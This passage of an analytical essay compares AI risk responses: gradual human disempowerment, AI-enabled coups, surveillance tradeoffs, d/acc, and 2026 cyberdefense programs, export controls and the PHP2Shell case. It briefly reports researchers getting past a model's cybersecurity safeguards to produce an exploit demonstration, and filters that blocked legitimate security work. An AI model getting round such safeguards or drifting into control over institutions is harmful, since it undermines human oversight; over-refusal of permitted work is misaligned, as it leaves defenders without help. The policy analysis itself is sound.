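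Kulveit and colleagues think the losses in different areas would reinforce each other. If people can't earn a living, they might ask the state to tax AI companies and support them. That would help, but they would then depend entirely on a state that needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely more on AI advice, and consider the eventual loss of control "effectively irreversible".

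Not everyone accepts that this is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of it either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power, and that the remaining versions are less plausible than a coup. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could easily fail, because workers who lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted.

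If the gradual version ends with a few people in power, the remedies for coups should help against it. But they would not work against a version in which ministers, companies and voters each hand decisions to AI for sensible reasons, because there would be no plot to expose and no single decision that a court could forbid.

### Better advice and the two dangers

Better tools for leaders would do little to stop a lone attacker directly. Bostrom points out that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to another countermeasure. The main benefit of better tools would be time. If good analysis gave a government five years' warning of an easy way to make a virus, the government could restrict the equipment and pay for vaccines before the method spread. However, the 2021 agenda's problems with rare events suggest that nobody could check in advance whether such a warning was reliable.

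Forecasts could help more in a crisis between states, by correcting a misunderstanding before it leads to war. But a general, like the leader at the disputed border, might attack because an accurate forecast showed that a first strike would succeed.

The risk of capture depends much on who gets the tool. A would-be dictator could use an advisory system to decide which commanders to approach and which judges to replace first. Journalists or legislators could use the same system to detect the plan. Kulveit and colleagues include forecasting tools among their remedies, along with AI delegates that would represent ordinary people's interests. Giving such tools to the public or to several competing bodies would reduce the danger of capture, while giving the best one only to the head of government would increase it. The follow-up to the 2021 agenda added legislatures to the list of users, but not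 opposition parties, courts or reporters. A government that paid for these groups' tools would have to be willing to help its own critics.

Good advice could also speed up gradual disempowerment. If an AI adviser is right more often than the cabinet, ministers who overrule it will usually look foolish, and after a few years they may stop overruling it. Institutions would make fewer of the simple errors that the tools were supposed to correct, but people would have less practice in governing.

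### Data centers and decentralization

In the 1970s, Californian hobbyists hoped that small, cheap computers would free people from IBM's large machines, and the personal computer partly fulfilled that hope. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, observes in *All Watched Over* (2026) that AI is moving in the opposite direction. Developers make models more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the strongest systems need ever larger data centers. Barak worries that power could by default end up with the few parties that can afford these data centers, or with the AI itself.

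Concentrated computing power is a serious problem for the idea that distributed technology can protect people from a captured government. Suppose a government controls a data center with a million chips, and ten million citizens own computers that are each 1% as powerful as one of those chips. Together they have a tenth of the government's computing power, spread over slow home connections. They can't train a model to match the government's, and if they rent time in somebody else's data center, the government can identify the owner and apply pressure.

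Some defenses, though, work even if the defender has much less computing power than the attacker. A common type of encryption uses a 128-bit key, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A data center that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, while a cheap phone can encrypt a message almost instantly. The encryption protects the message only if nobody steals the phone or finds a flaw in the cipher, and a data center running many AI researchers might find one.

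Barak denies that the size of data centers determines who will rule. He thinks people can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against freedom, and that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He also warns that governments have used real dangers to justify taking away freedoms. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but that Americans later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

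Barak's main evidence is that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. This is a good reason to divide control over data centers, for instance by requiring a court to approve certain uses and having competing companies run the machines. It is a weaker reason to think that devices in people's homes would be enough. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but doesn't explain how. He also doubts that people can reach a decentralized future by centralized means, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a strong regulator to break up the companies.

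Large data centers are difficult to hide because they need a lot of electricity and special chips, which helps people who want to keep power in check. Legislators and foreign governments can find out that a large data center exists and demand to inspect it. This would be much harder with a thousand small machines in private basements.

### Choosing between the dangers

The dangers differ in how likely they are, how much harm they would do and whether people could recover.

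| | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass attack by a few people** | Unknown; Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons | Over a billion deaths in some cases | Survivors could rebuild, unless the weapon stayed easy to make |
| **Coup with AI** | Coups have been common, but rarely in rich democracies | Depends on the ruler; could include mass killing | Doubtful if the ruler no longer needs soldiers |
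| **Gradual loss of influence** | Disputed | People lose control of the economy and the state | Doubtful once people have no bargaining power |

The history of coups is better evidence than the history of lone attackers, because there have been hundreds of coups and no attack on the scale Bostrom fears. But those coups happened when armies consisted of people, so they may be a poor guide to how often future coups will succeed and how long the new rulers will last. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or the army changed sides. An AI army wouldn't change sides, and AI advisers could help an heir take over smoothly.

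People might disagree about surveillance because they differ on how bad tyranny would be compared with an attack, or on how well other defenses would work. Suppose that over some period the chance of a devastating attack is 5% and the chance of lasting tyranny is 2%. Strong surveillance would reduce the chance of an attack to 1% but raise the chance of tyranny to 4%. Since it lowers the first risk by four percentage points and raises the second by two, it is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than twice as bad as the attack. Now suppose that vaccines, filters and secure software would reduce the chance of an attack to 2% without any surveillance. Adding surveillance would then lower the risk of an attack by only one more point and still raise the risk of tyranny by two, so it would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than half as bad as the attack.

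A reasonable person will therefore favor stronger central institutions if they think that a devastating attack will soon be easy, that affordable defenses won't stop it, and that courts and voters can control the new powers. They will favor d/acc if they think that defenses can work in time and that AI will free rulers from the people who used to restrain them. Someone who thinks tyranny could be permanent will need a lot of evidence before giving a government more power, even if they consider tyranny unlikely.

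Neither danger strongly supports the specific proposals in the earlier debate. Bostrom's argument supports giving institutions the power to stop people, but the 2021 agenda mostly offers leaders better advice. The danger of capture supports dividing control over armies and data centers, but most of the technology that Buterin recommends protects people from diseases, hackers and lies.

Some central measures would reduce the danger of an attack without adding much to the danger of capture. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that people would not have their own synthesis machines. This would make it harder to build a dangerous virus at home. A corrupt official who took control of the system could use it to delay a rival's research, but not to read people's messages or arrest journalists.

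## Cyberdefense in 2026 and who received the strongest tools

Bostrom's idea of letting a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA has a parallel in cybersecurity. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic kept its best model from the public because it was so good at finding ways into other people's software. Anthropic gave the model only to organizations it had picked, a practice called restricted access. Meanwhile, other developers published models that anyone could download, and an American government competition had already produced free defensive tools. Central and distributed provision therefore coexisted for most of the year.

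### How Anthropic chose whom to protect

Anthropic announced on April 7 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave selected organizations access to the model instead of releasing it. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it to check their systems, as could more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

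On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

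This is a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool. A company with 200 places to give protects more people by giving one to the maker of an operating system than to a hospital that runs it, because the maker's repairs reach every customer. But the hospital also has old machines and software of its own that the maker can't repair. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and if that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

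The other difficulty was that a private company decided who got access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. Outsiders therefore could not check how it had applied its criteria. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security firm with the model can offer its customers something a rejected competitor can't. Axios also points out that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

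This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly, but a water company that it turned down had no court or regulator to appeal to. The company might have had one if a government agency had run the program. Anthropic seems to have seen the problem, since it suggested in its April announcement that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

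By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws by that date.

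| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious flaws, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive before they were checked. If the unchecked flaws are real and serious as often as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 real, serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

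Some of this gap is harmless, because many reports were only a few weeks old and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But the company concedes that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If one volunteer receives ten such reports and deals with them one at a time, the last fix arrives after 20 weeks. A model that is better at finding flaws would only make the queue longer. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that for this reason attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

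Companies patched many more flaws with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the comparison with the 75 is rough. It explains, convincingly, that the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a careful process for disclosing flaws. Who could make the repairs seems to have mattered more than who had the strongest model. This is encouraging for people who want to spread defensive tools widely, at least where the recipients have staff to use them.

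The queue is also a security risk. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them. A thief who got that list would have had many ways to break into the affected systems, so the security of those systems depended partly on Anthropic's own.

In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for a person to decide whether a patch is safe to accept. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee, probably needs a reviewer more than it needs drafted patches.

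### OpenAI's tiers and DARPA's open tools

OpenAI also vets defenders. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and confirming that a patch works. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

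OpenAI sold its model to the public but restricted certain uses, while Anthropic at first withheld its model from the public. On June 9, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with strong safeguards. When Fable 5 detected a risky cybersecurity request, a weaker model handled it instead. As Anthropic knew it would, this also blocked some legitimate security work.

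A third approach is to share the model's results but not direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Security customers with business plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 since August. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, which makes it much less useful to a customer with bad intentions. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

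Access widened further on October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets independent researchers and open-source maintainers apply for the lowest of three tiers, which includes Mythos models. Applicants need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The two higher tiers are for testing defenses by attacking them with permission, and only organizations can apply. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the highest tier, which covers systems such as power grids.

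Prices also fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) after the free credits ran out, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for the newest version.

In six months, access expanded from about 50 organizations to any maintainer who passed an identity check, described their security work and met some security rules. This weakens the complaint that AI companies decide who gets protected, but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. For the same reason, the program isn't decentralized defense, no matter how many people join.

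The AI Cyber Challenge comes closer. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran this competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed in 2021. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. The finalists released their systems as open source, so anyone can download, inspect and change them without asking DARPA.

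Here a central institution paid for a decentralized tool, a combination both sides of the debate could support. However, the systems need a language model to run, and the competitors relied on models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Someone who downloads one of these systems can have all of its code but still be unable to use it if the company providing the model cuts off access. An open-weight model would avoid that problem but would be somewhat less capable.

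### The export controls of June 2026

Defenders suddenly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, three days after the models came out. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone.

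The controls lasted until June 30. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed that they had been relaxed, and that the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again a few days earlier. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the public got Fable 5 back.

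The government and Anthropic give different accounts of the danger. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the model should stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers who got the more restricted Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

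If Anthropic is right, the controls took a useful tool from defenders to keep attackers from something they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to say so, but it publicly named the other models, which makes its claim easier to test. The official's reason also makes some sense. The government wanted a head start for itself, as Anthropic had wanted one for its partners, though a hospital abroad would have wanted one too.

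The Commerce Department's letter treated remote use of a model by any foreign person in the world as an export. Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown were struck by its reach. Their *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had for years told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

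The order had not been published, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The order and the dispute may be unconnected, but outsiders can't easily tell whether security was the only motive for an order they can't read. Buterin objects to this kind of discretion. A published rule applying to every company would have left much less room for suspicion.

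Anthropic resolved the matter partly by training a new filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced defenders who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### What a head start is worth

The best argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders with the strongest models time to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good models. How much this helps depends on how long their lead lasts and how quickly people install the repairs.

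Suppose a fix exists on the first day and people patch the same fraction of the remaining systems every month. If the average system takes *m* months to get the fix, the share still exposed after *t* months is *e* raised to the power −*t*/*m*. The table gives this share for several leads.

| Lead over attackers | Average patching time of 3 months | Average patching time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
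| 4 months | 26% exposed | 72% exposed |
| 6 months | 14% exposed | 61% exposed |
| 7 months | 10% exposed | 56% exposed |
| 10 months | 4% exposed | 43% exposed |

Only the ratio of the lead to the patching time matters, so halving the patching time does as much good as doubling the lead. A government that can keep a model secret for only six months could get the same benefit as a year of secrecy by helping slow owners patch twice as fast.

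Two organizations have estimated the lead by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes the wide range to differences between tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

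AISI presents the gap as preparation time for defenders. It warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so open models could take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview.

Uren is more pessimistic in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), arguing that freely available models have made it impossible to keep these abilities from criminals. Whether a six-month lead is long enough to matter depends mostly on how quickly owners patch. The lead removes 86% of the exposure for owners who take three months on average, but Uren's conclusion is closer to correct for those who take a year.

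The simple calculation overstates the benefit of restricted access. Defenders have to find the flaw, check it and write a fix before owners can install it. If that takes three months of a six-month lead, 37% of the faster owners' systems and 78% of the slower owners' are still exposed when the lead ends. Attackers may also get past a closed model's safeguards or steal the model, and then they won't need to wait for an open one.

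Averages also don't show which owners remain exposed. If half of all systems belong to owners who patch quickly and half to owners who patch slowly, 37% of systems are still exposed after six months, and more than four-fifths of those belong to the slow owners. As in the earlier example of companies sharing a network, the least capable defenders stay exposed the longest. No lead helps a system that will never get a fix. AsiaOne's figures implied that about 58% of the PHP hosts in one survey were running versions that had no fix. Even if the other owners patched within three months on average, about 64% of the hosts would still be exposed after six months.

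The order in which Anthropic widened access also matters. A lag of six to seven months from April 7 would end between early October and early November, and independent maintainers could apply for a Mythos model from October 6. If the usual lag held, the big software makers got the full head start, while a maintainer who joined in October had almost none of it left.

Defenders, like attackers, can use open-weight models. AISI notes that people can run them privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them. An organization that relied on one in June would have been unaffected when Anthropic shut off Fable 5. Open-weight models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far. The safeguards on these models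 hardly interfered with the tests, which helps both defenders and criminals.

Another finding by Epoch AI suggests that the most urgent delay is much shorter than six months. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the update, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Vetting customers can't prevent this, because anyone can download the model. If owners take three months on average to install a fix, about 93% are still exposed a week after it comes out. Automatic updates would help them more than a longer lead for Anthropic's partners.

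### What happened after the PHP fix

The PHP flaws provided a test of these arguments in October. Calif and Wiz had both found them with the help of AI. Neither company was a Glasswing launch partner, although Google, which shares a parent company with Wiz, was. The case therefore supports giving good models to a fairly wide circle of defenders, since nobody could have predicted in April that Calif would find these flaws.

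Finding a flaw may not be the hard part of cyberdefense. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years, so a better bug-finding model would have given them no new information.

The secret that Calif and its partners were keeping leaked shortly before the public fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix came out, and Amazon had seen one several days earlier. Such a leak is hard to avoid when many hosts, agencies and researchers must share a secret. Telling more defenders gets the fix to more people on the first day, but it also raises the chance that someone will reveal the secret.

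Attempts then came quickly. By October 26, one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets, but nobody had yet publicly reported one on a real system.

Some early reports of damage to public bodies were wrong or at least unproven. On October 23, the security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. The clearest case of real damage came in November and involved the 25 servers and the network tied to the US government. That damage was serious for the people affected, but it reached a small fraction of the millions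 of servers that run PHP.

Whittaker credited secrecy, but SC Media UK's report suggests another explanation, that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably on servers with different settings. If secrecy prevented a disaster, then a small group with early access did its job. But if the flaws were just hard to use, the world was lucky, and a similar leak could turn out much worse. Many attempts achieved little even after the secret was out, which gives the second explanation some support. However, Trail of Bits, a security firm that came second in DARPA's competition, said it had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers. It kept the exploit private, so secrecy about how to use the flaws may have mattered as well as secrecy about the flaws themselves.

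In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins doesn't answer the question, because warnings that persuade people to patch also prevent break-ins. Taking a site offline for a day was a real loss for its owner, but it was probably reasonable given what anyone knew on October 21. Two days after the emergency fixes, PHP's maintainers warned of another critical flaw, though it affected only servers with unusual settings (The Hacker News, 2026).

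### The dispute over cryptography research

A weakness in a widely used encryption method could affect banks, phones and governments at the same time. Owners couldn't fix it by installing a single patch, as they can with a flaw in one program such as PHP.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

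The two companies replied on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, disagrees with slowing down. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of weaknesses but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause mainly delays the people who would design replacements.

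The head-start calculation supports both sides here. Replacing an encryption method can take many years, because every device that uses it has to change. If the average device took five years, about 90% would still be exposed after six months. That is a good reason to want a pause if it could hold back attackers for a decade, but if rivals are close behind, as Goldwasser thinks, researchers should start on replacements immediately, since a lead of a few months would protect hardly anyone. The lag between closed and open-weight models supports Goldwasser's view, although a model that can find software flaws may not be able to find weaknesses in encryption.

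The NSA is also an awkward institution to put in charge. It protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, so it can have a reason to keep a weakness secret instead of getting it fixed. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use. The flaw leaked and was used in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many of the hospitals had not installed it.

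## Why attention moved toward defensive technology

The two proposals for resilience to AI came from different people writing for different readers, so the second did not simply replace the first. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for machine learning researchers and proposed giving leaders better forecasts. In 2023, Buterin joined an argument among technology enthusiasts with an essay that proposed giving everybody better protection. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress through markets. Buterin shared the enthusiasm but wanted to choose the direction of that progress.

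The idea of prioritizing defensive technology is also older than the story suggests, and after 2021 it mostly just gained attention. Bostrom had proposed speeding up protective technologies in 2002. Cyberdefense made up half of the 2021 section on systemic safety and was rated above decision-making. Buterin's funding for vaccines and clean air also dates from 2021.

### From tools for leaders to a strategy for states

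Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 agenda, did not come to favor decentralization. In 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons and relies on governments to manage it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, if one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. For nonproliferation, governments would keep track of advanced chips, while developers would guard their models' parameters and stop terrorists from misusing the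 models. Competitiveness includes making chips at home and using AI in the armed forces.

This reliance on states comes partly from a view about whether AI favors offense or defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread widely if it favors defense, but not if it favors catastrophic attacks. Buterin could accept that rule, but they disagree with him about which of the two AI favors. In biology, they argue, a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because they can't shut the machines down or because the company that wrote the software has closed.

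They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as Chrome. This fits what happened in 2026, when Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox while volunteers elsewhere fell far behind. The exception also weakens their conclusion a little, because a government could pay to have a water system's software patched at closer to Chrome's pace.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also opposes concentrating control of AI in one place. It rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot the site and China would probably not wait for it to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry that a monopoly on AI could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Buterin had raised a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead. But Hendrycks and his co-authors would divide power among rival states, which would give a hospital or a household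 no more control than before. They are dismissive of the view that AI should be unrestricted and that American companies should keep releasing their models' parameters.

The larger change since 2021 is that the later paper describes managing AI's risks as "not primarily a technical challenge", whereas the earlier one called for researchers to build tools. An engineer can patch a known flaw in a developer's computers, for example, but dealing with employees who might steal the model requires constant adjustment. Much of the change may come from writing for governments, which can enforce export controls, rather than for machine learning researchers, who can't. Hendrycks is only one of the four 2021 authors, so his later work doesn't show what the other three now think.

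### Protection without decentralization

People who turned to defensive technology may have lost interest in improving leaders' judgment, lost faith in central institutions, or both. Buterin treats the two as separable. In *d/acc*, he considers what remains of his idea when each part is dropped, and he describes defensive technology without decentralization as a distinct position with "permanent appeal" to some people. He objects that the center itself may be the source of the danger.

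Matt Clifford, who co-founded the startup investor Entrepreneurs First, adopted much the same position under the name def/acc. In 2023 he advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the AI summit at Bletchley Park. He then returned to investing. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes a choice between blunting the spear, by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, and strengthening the shield, by building better defenses. Clifford decided that he could best strengthen the shield in the private sector.

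Clifford recommends Buterin's essay but doesn't ask founders to decentralize anything. One question he wanted them to work on was what tools governments will need against terrorists with stronger cyber capabilities. The program ran in 2024, according to Clifford's website. The people who agreed to help included Britain's former chief scientific adviser, a former head of its Vaccine Taskforce, and Eric Schmidt, who the following year published a strategy that relied on states.

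Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks. If Entrepreneurs First then invested, it gave them $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Investors need companies that can make money, so they favor defenses that customers will pay for. A bank will buy better cyberdefense, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably won't, even if the volunteer's code protects more people.

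Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which seems too generous. He gives the example of missile defense, which he suggests could stop a nuclear war in its first minutes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list a missile shield among the possible "superweapons", because a country that could block retaliation might feel free to strike first. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt to build such a shield during the Cold War, which failed despite heavy investment. Clifford's claim is more plausible for defenses such as air filters, which don't make a first strike more attractive.

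### Where the money went

Funders' rules are a better guide to how far decentralization spread than essays are. The table compares four programs.

| Program | Money | Who or what qualifies | Is decentralization required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi | Part of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall | Open-source work on airborne disease | Only in ownership and inspection |
| Entrepreneurs First's def/acc program | $250,000 for each company it backed | Founders of defensive technology companies | No |
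| UK systemic safety grants | £8.5 million in total | Researchers at universities, businesses, civil society groups or public bodies | No such condition among the published terms |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program | More than $130 million in early grants | Work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | No stated requirement |

Balvi comes closest to requiring decentralization, but its open-source rule covers only one of the term's three senses. A national laboratory could publish its vaccine recipe and still be the only one able to make the vaccine. Balvi's projects include cheap tests, masks and research on the causes of Long Covid. The same windfall also created CryptoRelief, which first responded to the immediate Covid-19 crisis and later turned to building up medical research in India.

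Britain announced its grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes a first phase worth £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each of around 20 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* later named 20 winners, who were to safeguard critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare. The program shares the phrase "systemic safety" with the 2021 agenda, but it covers more than using machine learning against cyberattacks and bad decisions. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, a government body could host a grant, so the program could strengthen central institutions directly.

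The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has by far the most to spend. It describes its $25 billion as an initial commitment to two programs, one on AI resilience and the other on life sciences and curing diseases. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, repeats the total without saying how much of it is for resilience. Zaremba reports that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the $25 billion.

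For comparison, the foundation announced $100 million for health in April 2026, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million more in September. On these figures, resilience received about 37% of the money announced for the two programs. If the whole commitment followed the same pattern, resilience would get roughly $9 billion, but a few early announcements are a poor guide to a foundation's spending over many years. OpenAI said in March that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year, a sum that also covers jobs and community programs.

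Even the $130 million is only partly for defensive technology. It also funds research on how AI affects children and teenagers, and work on model safety, which changes the AI rather than the world around it. For comparison, the US government had been spending about $125 million a year on wastewater monitoring alone.

Several of the foundation's priorities resemble Buterin's. Zaremba wants protections that work against many pathogens, such as indoor air cleaning, and cybersecurity help for organizations that can't afford much of it. But his historical examples mostly involve institutions rather than protections people can buy for themselves, such as smoke alarms. Cities became safer from fire through hydrant networks, fire departments and building codes, and electricity became safer through independent testing, a national code and public investment.

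The move from judgment to protection is therefore better documented than the move from central institutions to many defenders. Clifford and Zaremba both mainly emphasize protection. Only Buterin's fund requires any decentralization, and only of one kind, and he favored decentralization long before 2021. These programs can't show how much total spending changed, because their founders designed them around defense or resilience from the start. A count of all AI safety grants before and after 2023 would be much stronger evidence.

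### Which explanations fit the dates

Covid-19 may have contributed to the shift, but the timing does not fit well, since the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues appeared about a year and a half into the pandemic and already mentions it. They cite Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that even groups of people struggle with rare and extreme events, and conclude that AI systems will have to be unusually robust. Buterin instead concluded from the pandemic that central institutions can create the danger. The pandemic clearly influenced him, since he was funding work on Covid-19 two years before he wrote about d/acc. But neither Clifford nor Zaremba gives distrust of health authorities as a reason for turning to defense.

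The pandemic may have drawn attention to defensive technology more through what people learned from it than through lost trust in institutions. *d/acc* says that basic research on viruses has made it much clearer how to build better defenses, especially the discovery that airborne transmission is the most important kind to guard against. That discovery could lead a funder to buy air filters even if they trust every health agency.

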